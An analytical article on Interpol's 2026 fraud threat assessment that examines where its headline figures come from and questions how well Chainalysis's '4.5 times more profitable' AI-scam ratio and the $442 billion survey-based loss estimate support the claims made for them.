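# Interpol's 2026 fraud assessment and the evidence that AI makes scams more profitable

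## What Interpol published in March 2026

Interpol, the International Criminal Police Organization, is an inter-governmental body that helps police in 196 member countries work together. Its General Secretariat, based in Lyon, runs shared criminal databases and a secure messaging network. Each member country's police run a National Central Bureau, which communicates with the General Secretariat and the other bureaus, according to Interpol's website.

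Interpol published its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) on 16 March, two years after the first edition in 2024. According to the assessment, fraud cost the world an estimated $442 billion in 2025, and fraud that uses artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimated 4.5 times more profitable than fraud that does not. The assessment also reports that AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a task over many steps with software tools, can now run a fraud scheme from start to finish.

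Interpol wrote the assessment mainly for police and governments. It covers the frauds that most threaten people and companies, how criminals' methods are changing, and the weaknesses they exploit, and it ends with recommendations. In the foreword, Secretary General Valdecy Urquiza invites readers to take it as "a call to awareness and action". The United Kingdom helped pay for the assessment. According to the UK government's *Global taskforce launched to hunt down overseas scammers* (2026), the UK also sponsored the summit where Interpol launched it and is funding a new Interpol task force on scam centres. The assessment was released as part of a campaign, but this doesn't mean that the UK shaped its figures.

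Interpol and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime hosted that summit, the Global Fraud Summit, in Vienna on 16 and 17 March. More than 1,300 people from governments, police forces, companies and civil society took part. It followed a much smaller British meeting in 2024, which a UN official recalled in the opening session (United Nations, 2026). Interpol (2026) reported at the close that representatives of 47 countries and organisations had pledged specific actions.

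The assessment draws on information from member countries, Interpol's own databases and case files, international organisations, academics, companies and public sources. The mix varies a good deal by topic. Interpol can use information from police forces on scam centres and sextortion, but its most striking statements about AI are sourced, in footnotes, to company publications. According to a disclaimer, the text "has not been formally edited", which may explain some of the inconsistencies described below.

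### The kinds of fraud

Interpol defines "financial fraud" as illegal deception for financial gain at the expense of a person or private entity. The definition excludes fraud against governments, such as false benefit claims.

Police report business email compromise (BEC) to Interpol more often than any other type of fraud. A criminal breaks into or imitates a company's email, poses as an executive or a supplier, and gets an employee to send money to the wrong account. In 2023, a workers' union in Massachusetts lost $6.4 million when it sent a payment to the wrong account because of an email that seemed to come from its investment manager. BEC is a form of impersonation fraud, in which the offender poses as a person or institution that the victim knows or could plausibly deal with, such as a bank, a tax office or a grandchild in trouble. Interpol has also seen a rise in fake kidnappings,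 where criminals send AI-generated pictures or videos of a relative and demand a ransom.

In investment fraud, criminals persuade people to put money into fake ventures, usually through a website or trading app that the criminals control. They often return the first stake with a supposed profit so that the victim invests more, then disappear with the larger sum. In romance fraud, the offender builds a false relationship and asks for money to meet invented emergencies. In romance baiting, which combines the two methods, the offender builds the relationship and then recommends a cryptocurrency investment. Someone posing as a lawyer or police officer may later defraud victims of these frauds again by promising to recover their money for a fee.

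Identity fraud, by contrast, can happen without the victim taking part. The criminal obtains someone's personal data through deceptive messages (phishing), hacking or theft, and uses it to open accounts or take money. In synthetic identity fraud, the criminal combines real details with AI-generated ones to invent a person. In advance-payment fraud, which is older and simpler, the victim pays up front for goods, a job, an inheritance or a lottery prize that never arrives.

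Sextortion means demanding money by threatening to publish sexual images, real or AI-generated. It is blackmail rather than deception, but Interpol includes it because fraudsters increasingly combine it with the other methods. The assessment also covers insurance fraud, where the victim is usually the insurer.

These categories overlap. A romance-baiting case is also an investment fraud, and a forged supplier email is both BEC and impersonation. Interpol ranks the types by region without giving counts, so the rankings give only a rough picture of what police are dealing with.

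### The main findings

Interpol argues that AI lowers the cost of fraud and the skill it requires. Language models write persuasive messages and help to profile victims. Voice cloning, which produces speech in a particular person's voice, now needs only ten seconds of recorded audio, according to a press release by the cybersecurity company Group-IB that Interpol cites. Sellers on hidden online markets offer "synthetic identity kits" with video avatars, cloned voices and biometric data. People who could not build such tools can rent or buy them, an arrangement known as fraud-as-a-service.

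Interpol has its own evidence for part of this. Member countries have reported AI-assisted synthetic identities, and reports from every region mention AI-generated images in recent sextortion cases. But Interpol gives no count of AI-enabled cases, so the "global surge" it reports is a judgement based on what police have told it. Some of its statements go further than the sources cited for them. Interpol writes in the introduction, without a footnote, that these advances have made traditional detection methods and prevention messages "largely ineffective", yet it urges governments to issue more public warnings.

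Some of the growth does not depend on new technology. Interpol describes trafficking networks in West and Central Africa that pose as multi-level marketing companies, charge recruits a fee for a non-existent job, and then force them to bring in relatives and friends. The networks use messaging apps, mobile money and personal contacts, a model Interpol calls "low-tech".

The findings on scam centres rest on more police reporting. These are sites where many workers carry out online fraud, often after traffickers have lured them with false job offers and held them by force. By late 2025 Interpol had recorded trafficked victims of nearly 80 nationalities, up from 66 in the first quarter of that year. Centres first clustered in Southeast Asia, but police have since reported them in the Middle East, West Africa, Central America and elsewhere. The number of nationalities shows how widely the traffickers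 recruit but gives little indication of how many people they hold, and the document is imprecise about that. The key findings put hundreds of thousands of people in the centres, "many of whom" work under force, but an infographic two pages later puts the number of trafficking victims in the hundreds of thousands, from "more than 80" nationalities. European centres resemble boiler rooms, offices where salespeople push bad investments by telephone, and Interpol seldom finds trafficking in them.

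Interpol also sees sextortion becoming a routine part of other frauds in scam centres. Trafficked workers have said they were told to follow an investment script and, if the target did not pay, to obtain sexual images and blackmail the target with them. Interpol calls such combinations hybrid fraud and expects them to increase, since offenders can still make money when the first approach fails. Member countries in North America have reported offenders threatening boys aged 14 to 17 with AI-generated images.

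Interpol's evidence on terrorism is considerably weaker than its summary, which says that terrorist groups in Africa "have been found to rely on fraud schemes" for resources. The only case it describes in detail is a Ponzi scheme (one that pays early investors with later investors' money) that posed as a cryptocurrency trading platform and took an estimated $562 million from more than 100,000 people in at least 17 countries. Investigators found several high-value cryptocurrency wallets "potentially linked" to terrorist financing in Central Africa. Interpol also names Nigeria and Cameroon as main sources of such funding, but doesn't say how much money is involved. This evidence makes some connection between fraud and terrorist financing plausible, but it doesn't show that the groups rely on fraud.

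Finally, Interpol finds that police forces are cooperating better. In 2024 and 2025, it supported member countries in more than 1,500 fraud cases in which victims reported losing a total of $1.1 billion.

### The risk ratings

Interpol rates the global risk from financial fraud as HIGH, based on a questionnaire for its member countries. Interpol asked them whether, over the next three to five years, fraud on their own territory would no longer exist, diminish significantly, diminish slightly, stabilise, increase, or increase significantly. It also asked them to rate the harm fraud would do to the economy, society, health, governance and security as none, minor, moderate, major or severe. It combined the answers using what it calls a "weighted analytical methodology" to produce a rating for each of these five domains and an overall rating, for the world and for every region. It does not publish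 the weights or the number of countries that replied.

| Region | Overall risk | What countries expect | Domains rated HIGH | Rise in fraud-related Notices and Diffusions, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | HIGH | Significant escalation | Economy, society, governance, security | 60% |
| Europe | HIGH | Escalation | All five | 69% |
| Americas and the Caribbean | MODERATE | Increase | Economy, society | 40% |
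| Asia and the Pacific | MODERATE | Increase | Economy, society | 47% |
| Middle East and North Africa | MODERATE | Stabilisation | Economy | 17% |
| World | HIGH | Significant escalation | Economy, society, security | 54% |

Countries in Africa and in Asia and the Pacific expect moderate harm to governance, but the governance rating is HIGH for Africa and MODERATE for Asia and the Pacific, presumably because the two regions differ in how fast they think fraud will grow. Major harm seems to be enough by itself for a HIGH rating, however, since the Middle East and North Africa expects fraud to stabilise and still rates the risk to its economy as HIGH.

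The global rating is HIGH even though three of the five regions are rated MODERATE. This is not necessarily a mistake, because Africa and Europe contain many of Interpol's member countries, and their pessimism could raise the global rating if every country's answer counted equally. Outsiders cannot check this without the weights. The rating pools the expectations of national authorities, and Interpol describes no loss figures or crime counts going into it. It also hides disagreement, since one region does not expect growth.

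In a separate exercise, Interpol ranked financial fraud among the top five global crime threats, alongside money laundering and trafficking in cocaine, heroin and synthetic drugs. It scored criminals' capability, reach and impact, using police data and reports from member countries. Because this ranking covers the present, fraud in Asia and the Pacific can be a high-level threat today and a MODERATE risk for the years ahead.

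### What the 54 per cent measures

The last column of the table shows that fraud-related Notices and Diffusions rose by 54 per cent between 2024 and 2025, the most widely repeated figure from Interpol's own records. Interpol's *About Notices* defines a Notice as an alert or request for cooperation, issued by the General Secretariat when a member country asks for one and visible to police in all member countries. A Diffusion serves the same purposes, but the requesting country sends it directly to the countries it chooses. Notices are colour-coded by purpose. A Red Notice seeks the arrest of a wanted person and, according to Interpol's *International Notices system* (2025), requires an arrest warrant or court order. A Blue Notice seeks information about someone in an investigation, and a Purple Notice describes a criminal method.

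For the assessment, Interpol counted all valid Notices and Diffusions from 2024 and 2025 that carried the offence codes for banking and financial fraud or commercial fraud. The count therefore measures police requests. A swindler with ten thousand victims may be the subject of a single Red Notice, or none if nobody has identified the swindler. A request sent in 2025 may concern a fraud committed years earlier. Even if the amount of fraud stays the same, the count can rise because police open more cross-border cases, turn to Interpol more readily, or get new tools.

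Use of the system is growing for crime in general. *Turkish Announcement on the Return of Internationally Wanted Suspects Raises Questions* (Bromund, 2026), written for the law firm Grossman Young, reports that Red Notices for all offences rose by almost 26 per cent over the same period, from 15,548 to 19,568. Bromund adds that such totals indicate only the overall level of activity in the system, and that changes in the types of Notice make years hard to compare. One such change during Interpol's period was the Silver Notice, for tracing criminal assets, which began as a pilot in January 2025 (Interpol, *Silver Notice*). The Basel Institute on Governance counted only 133 Silver Notices and 35 Diffusions for all types of crime by November 2025, so the change can explain very little of the rise.

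Interpol does not explain what it means by "valid", which may also affect the growth figure. If it means still in force on the day of counting, requests from 2024 would have had an extra year to lapse or be withdrawn, making the growth look larger than it was.

Fraud requests still grew about twice as fast as Red Notices overall. The two counts are not exactly comparable, because the fraud figure also includes notices of other colours and Diffusions, but a gap of that size suggests that police gave fraud more attention relative to other crimes. An increase in fraud would be one good reason for that, but the figures don't show how large any increase was or whether it was the reason.

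Interpol uses the 54 per cent figure in two ways. The key findings and the press release by Interpol (2026) present it as evidence that police are collaborating more effectively. The chapter on losses uses it to illustrate "the global scale of the crisis", and in Vienna Urquiza cited it directly after telling the audience that the threat was accelerating. The first interpretation is closer to what a Notice is, a request for cooperation, although a count of requests does not show whether anyone answered them. A smaller error is that the key findings attribute "the majority" of these requests to European countries, while the later chapter gives Europe's share as 38 per cent, the largest of any region.

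Interpol's figures were easy to confuse. The Irish Examiner's headline presented Europe's 69 per cent rise in Notices and Diffusions as a rise in fraud itself: "Interpol: Fraud up by 70% and will escalate further due to AI".

### Where the three headline claims come from

The three claims about losses, profits and AI agents all come from sources outside Interpol. The $442 billion comes from a 2025 consumer survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an association of companies and public bodies. The 4.5 figure comes from a January 2026 blog post by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments on public blockchains. As an example of agents that run entire schemes, Interpol cites an August 2025 misuse report from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

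Interpol cites all of these sources in footnotes, and the assessment is worded fairly carefully. It calls the $442 billion "one estimate", after warning that victims report too little for anyone to measure fraud well. It says that AI-enabled schemes "are estimated to be 4.5 times more profitable", in a paragraph about why such schemes will probably spread. The 4.5 figure is not among the assessment's key findings.

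The press release puts this finding first, stating without a source or the word "estimated" that "AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* (2026) then presents the 4.5 figure as something that "investigators believe", which makes a company's analysis of cryptocurrency payments sound like a police finding. Similarly, the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* (2026), by a delegate to the summit, credits the $442 billion figure to Interpol's report without mentioning the survey behind it.

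The largest change came from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which also supplied Interpol with the loss estimate. Its *From Vienna to Global Action* (2026) says that AI-driven scams have "success rates" four to five times higher than traditional ones, "according to INTERPOL's latest research". A success rate is the share of targets who fall for a scam, while profit also depends on how many people the criminals reach, how much each victim pays and what the operation costs to run. A scam that fools a smaller share of its targets can still earn more if it reaches enough people or picks richer ones.

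## Payments traced on blockchains and the 4.5 figure

Interpol's 4.5 figure comes from a blog post that Chainalysis published on 13 January 2026. The company traces payments on public blockchains (shared ledgers on which anyone can see transfers of a cryptocurrency) and sells this service to police forces, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. On 14 January, its head of cyber threat intelligence gave the same numbers to a United States Senate committee. According to Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, scam operations that had paid a seller of AI tools in cryptocurrency took in an average of $3.2 million each, while operations with no visible payment of that kind averaged $719,000. The first amount is about 4.5 times the second.

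The figure compares two groups of scams, which may differ in many ways besides AI. Chainalysis did not measure how individual scams' earnings changed after they adopted AI. How much the comparison can show depends on how the company groups payments into scams and decides which scams use AI.

### Grouping addresses into scam operations

A cryptocurrency address works somewhat like an account number with no name attached. Anyone can create thousands of them, and a scam usually collects money through many. To measure what one scam earns, an analyst has to work out which addresses the same people control and then establish that those addresses belong to a scam.

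The most common method for Bitcoin, called the multi-input heuristic, groups addresses that fund the same payment. A payment can draw on several addresses at once, and the payer needs the secret key to each. If addresses A and B fund one payment, the same person probably holds both keys. If B and C later fund another, the analyst adds C to the group. The method fails when strangers combine their payments in one transaction to hide who paid whom (a CoinJoin), so analysts try to remove those transactions first.

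*Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) used this method to expand a list of known fraud addresses. The expanded list had 69 groups containing 1,563 addresses for fake online trading, and 147 groups containing 968 addresses for sextortion emails. The researchers avoided other grouping rules because those too often put strangers' addresses together. The choice of rule can noticeably change the results. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) compared a basic grouping with one that also involves guessing which address receives a payer's change. With the second, the measured flow of bitcoin from 15 darknet markets (hidden online markets for illegal goods) to exchanges was 13.8 per cent larger for the same payments.

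However, most illicit payments no longer use Bitcoin. Chainalysis reports in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) that stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows that of a currency such as the dollar, made up 63 per cent of illicit transaction volume. On the blockchains that carry most stablecoins, a transfer normally has a single sending address, so the multi-input heuristic usually can't be applied. Analysts depend more on where the money goes next. For example, Chainalysis found that a fake job site posing as a record label and a romance-baiting scam sent their takings to the same collection wallets. The security company Proofpoint had separately concluded that the same people ran both.

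Chainalysis combines such tracing with information from outside the blockchain. A single victim's payment can lead it to hundreds of others, and the charity International Justice Mission helps it identify wallets that belong to particular scam compounds. Since 2024, its totals for some crimes have also included suspected cases, where an unknown address merely behaves like known criminals' addresses. Burns Koven doesn't say whether the AI comparison includes suspected scams.

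Outsiders have seldom been able to check this kind of work. According to *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, by Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), researchers have rarely tested even the multi-input heuristic against reliable records of who owned the addresses. Chainalysis is one of the few companies whose labels have been tested. *Ghost Clusters*, by Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, compared them with records from three services that police had seized: BestMixer, which disguised the origin of coins, and the darknet markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. According to Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, Chainalysis had identified 25 per cent of the sampled addresses for BestMixer, 79 per cent for Hansa Market and 95 per cent for Wall Street Market, and its false positive rate was never above 0.15 per cent. Its labels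 are therefore very likely correct, but they can miss a large part of a service. None of the three services was a scam, and BestMixer existed to defeat tracing, so coverage of scams could be quite different.

Missing addresses make Chainalysis's totals too low, as the company acknowledges. Their effect on an average per operation is harder to predict. If Chainalysis finds half of a scam's addresses, it may record only half of its revenue. If it mistakes one organisation for five scams, it records five small operations and counts only the one that paid an AI seller as AI-linked. These errors could push the 4.5 figure up or down. One plausible bias would push it up, because analysts who study the marketplaces where AI sellers advertise probably find more of the addresses of scams that buy there, which makes those scams look larger.

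### What makes an operation AI-linked

Chainalysis calls a scam AI-linked if it can trace money between the scam's addresses and those of an AI vendor. These vendors are Chinese sellers of face-swap, deepfake and language-model tools, often on the messaging app Telegram. All other scams go into the comparison group. Burns Koven does not say how many operations are in each group, how large a payment has to be, or whether it has to come before the revenue. If the payment can come afterward, an operation that earned $3 million and then spent $200 on face-swapping would count as a $3 million AI-linked scam.

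The payment also doesn't show what the buyer did with the tool. Criminals use face-swap software both to deceive victims and to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, according to *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) by TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis. Some buyers may have wanted help moving stolen money, in which case the AI played no part in persuading anyone to pay.

The comparison group, by contrast, almost certainly contains scams that use AI. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which leave no trace on a blockchain. Others may not need to buy from a specialist. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes scam compounds rapidly adopting AI tools that are easy to obtain.

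An earlier Chainalysis estimate suggests that there are many such scams. In May 2025, as Jakobson reported in *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year*, the company estimated that scammers who use AI received 60 per cent of the money reaching known scam wallets, up from a little over 20 per cent in 2024. That estimate seems to have used a wider definition of AI use that included phishing bots and voice cloning. At 4.5 times the average revenue of the rest, scams with a payment link could account for 60 per cent of the money by themselves only if about a quarter of all scam operations had such a link. That seems unlikely, because on Huione Guarantee, the Cambodian-run marketplace where many of these sellers advertised, Chainalysis counted only 2,345 transfers in 2024 among scams and four kinds of vendor, and AI sellers were among those with the fewest.

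Chainalysis compared scams that visibly bought from a particular criminal market with all other scams, but Interpol presents the resulting 4.5 figure as a comparison of fraud with and without AI. The second group includes scams whose use of AI is hidden. Including them doesn't inflate the figure, and if AI does raise a scam's revenue, it makes the figure too low by raising that group's average.

### More payments, not larger ones

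Burns Koven gives two daily measures alongside the average revenue per operation.

| Measure | Link to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average number of transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The median is the middle value when all operations are ranked by size, so a few very large ones barely affect it. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked group and $133 for the other, a difference of less than 4 per cent. On this calculation, nearly all of the ninefold advantage in daily revenue comes from receiving more payments rather than larger ones.

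The $138 and $133 figures come from dividing a median by an average, so they are only a rough guide and not real payment sizes. The average payment that Chainalysis recorded across all scams in 2025 was $2,764, about 20 times as much, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. The gap arises because a few very large scams raise the averages but not the medians. At $518 a day, a scam would need almost four years to collect $719,000.

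The averages alone lead to a similar conclusion. AI-linked scams had 9 times as many transfers a day as other scams but only 4.5 times the total revenue. If both groups had operated for equally long, payments to the AI-linked scams would be about half as large on average. For their payments to be larger, they would need to have run for less than half as long. That is possible, since Burns Koven says they grow faster, but she doesn't say how long either group lasted.

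Burns Koven of Chainalysis argues that the greater number of transfers shows AI is helping scammers reach and handle more victims at once, and that the greater revenue suggests AI is making the larger scams more persuasive. The numbers fit the first claim better than the second, because there is no sign that victims are sending more money each time. They don't rule out the second claim, since a more persuasive scam could instead lead more people to pay.

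She also reports that 76 per cent of AI-linked scams fall in the quarter of a chart for scams with both high daily revenue and many daily transfers. The significance of that figure depends on where Chainalysis set the cutoffs for "high" and "many", which she doesn't explain. The chart adds little independent evidence because it uses the same two measures as the table.

### What the figure leaves out

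The 4.5 figure is a ratio of revenues, so it does not measure profit, which is what remains after scammers pay for workers, premises, software, stolen data and money laundering. Chainalysis can see money arriving at a scam's addresses but only some of the spending, because wages and rent need not pass through a blockchain.

The true ratio of profits could be well above or below the 4.5 ratio of revenues, as an example with invented costs shows. If an AI-linked operation takes in $3.2 million and spends $2.7 million, while another takes in $719,000 and spends $219,000, both make a profit of $500,000, although the first has 4.5 times the revenue. If AI instead allowed the first operation to replace most of its staff and spend only $200,000, its profit would be $3 million, six times that of the other.

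There is a reasonable argument that the true figure is above 4.5. According to TRM Labs' *How AI is Changing the Scale and Speed of Crypto Fraud*, AI reduces the need for human operators, and the cost of approaching one more victim falls towards zero. This argument concerns what automation makes possible, but TRM gives no accounts from real scams to show how far it has happened. In its August report, TRM Labs also notes that scam compounds still depend on a large trafficked workforce.

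Investment scammers often pay part of their revenue back to victims as early "profits". High-yield investment programmes, typically Ponzi schemes that promise implausible returns, are one of the two largest categories in Chainalysis's data. If Chainalysis counts every deposit in full, it overstates what the operators of these programmes keep. The effect on the ratio depends on which group contains more of these programmes.

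Chainalysis, not Interpol, was probably the first to describe the result as profit. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* attributes the phrase "4.5 times more profitable" to the company's January post. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, describing the same post, gives the figure as revenue, as Burns Koven does in her testimony. The post appears to have described the figure both ways, and Interpol used profit, which is less accurate.

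Interpol also applies the ratio to AI-enabled financial fraud in general, although Chainalysis studied only scams that take cryptocurrency. Chainalysis identified at least $14 billion in payments to these scams in 2025, and expects the total to pass $17 billion as it finds more addresses. Even $17 billion is about 4 per cent of the $442 billion Interpol cites for all fraud. Business email compromise, the most reported type of fraud, usually ends in a bank transfer, which public blockchains do not record.

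TRM Labs defends this kind of generalisation by arguing that the same people use the same tactics whether or not cryptocurrency is involved, so blockchain data are a reasonable proxy for crime more broadly. This is fairly convincing for romance baiting, because the same compounds can take payment in several ways. It is much less convincing for a forged invoice or a staged car accident, where the work, the victims and the use of AI are all different.

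### Large operations buy more tools

Even as a measure of cryptocurrency revenue, the 4.5 figure may reflect a selection effect more than any gain from AI. A large, professional scam has more money, more staff and more use for new software than two people working from a flat, so it would probably be more likely to buy AI tools even if they were useless.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. It has 100 large operations that each earn $5 million and 900 small ones that each earn $0.3 million. Half of the large operations and 5 per cent of the small ones (45) buy AI, which adds nothing to anyone's revenue.

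| | Bought AI | Did not buy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large operations, $5 million each | 50 | 50 |
| Small operations, $0.3 million each | 45 | 855 |
| Total revenue | $263.5 million | $506.5 million |
| Average revenue per operation | $2.77 million | $0.56 million |

A large operation earns $5 million and a small one earns $0.3 million, with or without AI. The average buyer earns about five times as much as the average non-buyer only because more than half of the buyers are large, compared with about one in 18 of the non-buyers.

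Using medians doesn't solve the problem, because they reduce the effect of a few extreme cases but don't correct for the two groups containing different kinds of scam. In the example, the median buyer is a large operation and the median non-buyer is a small one, so the medians differ almost seventeenfold. Chainalysis's figures show the same pattern, with a ratio of 9.3 for median daily revenue and 4.5 for average total revenue.

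How much selection can explain depends on how much more often large operations buy AI than small ones do. If only 10 of the 100 large operations bought AI and everything else stayed the same, buyers would earn about 1.5 times as much as non-buyers. If real purchases looked more like this, most of the 4.5 would need another explanation, so the example doesn't show that AI is useless to scammers. Chainalysis could make it much easier to estimate the effect of selection by publishing the share of AI buyers among scams of each size.

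Chainalysis's detection method adds to the problem because it links a scam to AI after recognising just one payment to an AI vendor. A scam that makes thousands of payments has more chances to make one that the company can identify than a scam that makes ten. Large operations would therefore be over-represented in the AI-linked group even if scams of all sizes used AI equally.

Other numbers in the same testimony suggest that selection is strong in these data. Burns Koven says that scams using phishing kits (ready-made packages for imitating real websites) are 688 times more effective "in dollar terms" than regular scams, with average payments four times as large. She says scams that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective, with payments twice as large. If regular scams earn anything like the $719,000 average, one using a phishing kit would earn nearly $500 million,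 and fewer than 30 of them would account for all $14 billion that Chainalysis identified in 2025. She doesn't define the baseline, so the real amounts may be far lower.

The 688-fold difference in revenue between scammers who buy phishing kits and those who don't is much more naturally explained by the size of their operations than by the kits. Organisations running huge text-message campaigns use phishing kits, and most small scams don't. The AI figure comes from a similar comparison of buyers and non-buyers and deserves the same caution, even though 4.5 seems more plausible because it is smaller. Taken at face value, the three figures would make AI by far the least valuable of the three purchases, which is not the conclusion readers drew from them.

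### Revenue before and after a purchase

A better test would follow the same operation over time. Chainalysis came closest to this a year earlier, in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. It traced payments to a seller on the Huione Guarantee marketplace in amounts matching the advertised price of the seller's AI software. One buyer paid on 22 October, received money from a romance-baiting scam three days later, and received more on 31 October. Chainalysis also examined five major romance-baiting scams with links to the marketplace. When AI vendors' income rose, the scams' income rose 2 to 11 days later, and the vendors' income rose again 20 to 27 days after that. The company inferred that scammers were using the software on victims and using the proceeds to buy more of it.

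The order of events fits that account, and this is the most direct published evidence from blockchain data that buying AI leads to more revenue. But the delays are short for romance baiting, which the same report describes as a long con that can take months or even years before the victim pays. A victim who sent money three days after a software purchase had probably been talking to the scammers since well before the purchase. A face-swapped video call might have helped persuade the victim to pay, but the software can hardly account for the whole payment.

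Both incomes could also follow a shared calendar. Burns Koven shows that money flowing to romance-baiting scams has dropped during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday since around 2022. If scammers and their suppliers keep the same holidays and paydays, their incomes will tend to rise and fall together. Chainalysis could check this by testing whether payments to sellers of stolen data or web hosting precede scam revenue in the same way. If they do, the pattern reflects busy periods rather than AI. Five large scams, picked for their links to the marketplace, are also too few to represent thousands of others.

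To isolate the effect of AI, an analyst would need to compare the change in each buyer's revenue after its first purchase with the change at similar scams that didn't buy, because scams may well buy software when they are already growing. Suppose that buyers go from $5,000 to $6,000 a day, while scams of the same type, age and starting size that bought nothing go from $5,000 to $5,800. Only $200 of the buyers' $1,000 gain could be due to AI. Even this would be uncertain, since ambitious scammers might both buy AI and do other things to grow, and some of the supposed non-buyers would be using AI they had paid for elsewhere.

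Chainalysis should be able to do most of this already, because a blockchain records the time of every payment. Another test would be to check whether, after police shut down an AI seller, its customers' revenue fell compared with that of other scams. The closure of Huione Guarantee seems to have disrupted supply too little for this test, because according to Burns Koven its vendors moved to other platforms and carried on with little interruption. These methods would measure only revenue. To calculate profit, investigators would also need the scams' costs, perhaps from the account books that police seize in raids on scam centres.

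### Later figures

Chainalysis repeated the claim on 17 June 2026 in a report on approval phishing, in which victims unknowingly give a scammer permission to empty their cryptocurrency wallets. According to AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale*, the company again called AI-enhanced scams 4.5 times more profitable and put scam payments in 2025 at $14 billion to $17 billion. It did not break the result down by type of AI tool. Since the ratio and the range are the same as in January, the report appears to restate the original analysis rather than confirm it with a second measurement.

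News coverage has described the result more loosely. AMBCrypto says it covers scams that use AI-generated content, automation or other AI-assisted techniques, whereas Chainalysis tested for a payment to a vendor. The Next Web correctly mentions the "observable links" to vendors, but then explains the figures as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". The figures come from different operations and don't show what share of targets the scammers converted.

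Nobody appears to have published a direct criticism of the 4.5 figure. The closest is Marrinan's essay on the limits of blockchain statistics, which argues that companies such as Chainalysis underestimate crime because they report only what they can prove, and that readers should treat their totals as a minimum. That is sensible advice for the $14 billion but not for a ratio, because undercounting the two groups can make the ratio between them too high as easily as too low.

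TRM Labs has published several figures on the growth of AI-enabled scams, but none compares the earnings of scams with and without AI, so they neither confirm nor contradict the Chainalysis finding on that point. TRM Labs also estimates a larger total for scam payments in 2025. Its estimate was about $30 billion on a page last updated in April 2026, and by August it had raised this to $35 billion, roughly twice the Chainalysis figure. The two companies must define scams differently or cover different payments, and TRM Labs might well find a different average per operation as a result.

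The most quoted TRM figure is a rise of about 500 per cent in "AI-enabled scam activity" over a year. TRM does not say whether "activity" means money, scams or reports. Its August report is more informative because it separates scams that involved AI from reports that only mention it. The share of scam reports in which AI formed part of the scam has grown about 13-fold since 2022. References to AI in scam reports grew more, about 25-fold, but TRM attributes much of that to victims who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT to look into a scam they had already met.

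The 13-fold rise is still an imprecise measure of scammers' use of AI. It includes "AI-branded lures", such as fake trading bots, whose operators may use no AI; among cryptocurrency scams with active websites, 17 per cent claim to sell an AI product. Victims may also suspect deepfakes more readily now that they have heard of them. Both effects could inflate the figure, but many victims never realise that AI was involved, which is why TRM Labs regards the figure as a minimum. TRM doesn't estimate the size of these errors. Even so, scammers' use of AI has very likely risen a lot since 2022, when little of the technology was available to them.

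TRM also scores the adoption of AI in cryptocurrency crime on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall score rose from about 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026, with scams ahead of hacking, ransomware and drug sales. The score combines how common AI is, how many stages of a crime it reaches and how advanced its use is. TRM's experts use their judgement where they have no direct measurement. A type of scam could score highly because criminals use AI throughout it, even if AI doesn't increase their earnings.

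TRM's figures for financial losses are the weakest. By August 2026, reported losses from deepfake scams that year were 263 per cent higher than in all of 2025. Reported losses from AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but TRM warns that this increase reflects a very small base and a single outsized report.

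## Surveys of victims and the $442 billion figure

Blockchain records cover only fraud paid for in cryptocurrency. Interpol took its $442 billion estimate of the total cost of fraud from a survey that asked people how much they had lost. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) published the results in *Global State of Scams* (2025) with Feedzai, which sells fraud-prevention software to banks.

The publication also contains short essays by GASA's supporters, including Mastercard, Amazon and the acting head of Interpol's financial crime centre, who wrote that he was pleased to support it. Interpol was therefore connected with the survey before citing it, though nothing suggests that it took part in the calculation. As an alliance against scams, GASA has some interest in publishing a large figure, but it has changed its method twice since 2024, and both changes seem designed to remove exaggeration.

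### How GASA counted losses

The research agency Opinium gave a 15-minute online questionnaire to 46,000 adults in 42 markets. It surveyed 1,000 people in most markets, but 2,500 in the United States, 2,000 each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and 500 in Ireland. It recruited them from online research panels, which are usually made up of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Opinium set quotas for age, gender and region, and weighted the answers so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the adult population.

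Quotas and weights of this kind do not correct for income, education or internet use. Nearly half of the respondents had a university degree, even though the survey included Pakistan, Nigeria and Kenya. GASA found that people with more education were more likely to lose money to scams, so a sample with too many graduates probably overstates the number of victims.

Respondents read descriptions of 12 kinds of scam, including fake investments, purchases that never arrived and card details used without permission. Opinium then asked how much they had lost to scams in total in the past 12 months, including any money they later got back. About 30 per cent of those who lost money recovered at least part of it, so victims' final losses were less than $442 billion.

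GASA publishes its full calculation for the United States, where 558 of the 2,500 respondents had lost money:

558 ÷ 2,500 × 267,081,433 adults = 59.6 million victims

59.6 million victims × $1,086.70 average loss = $64.8 billion

The world total is presumably the sum of 42 calculations like this one.

### A few large answers can change the total

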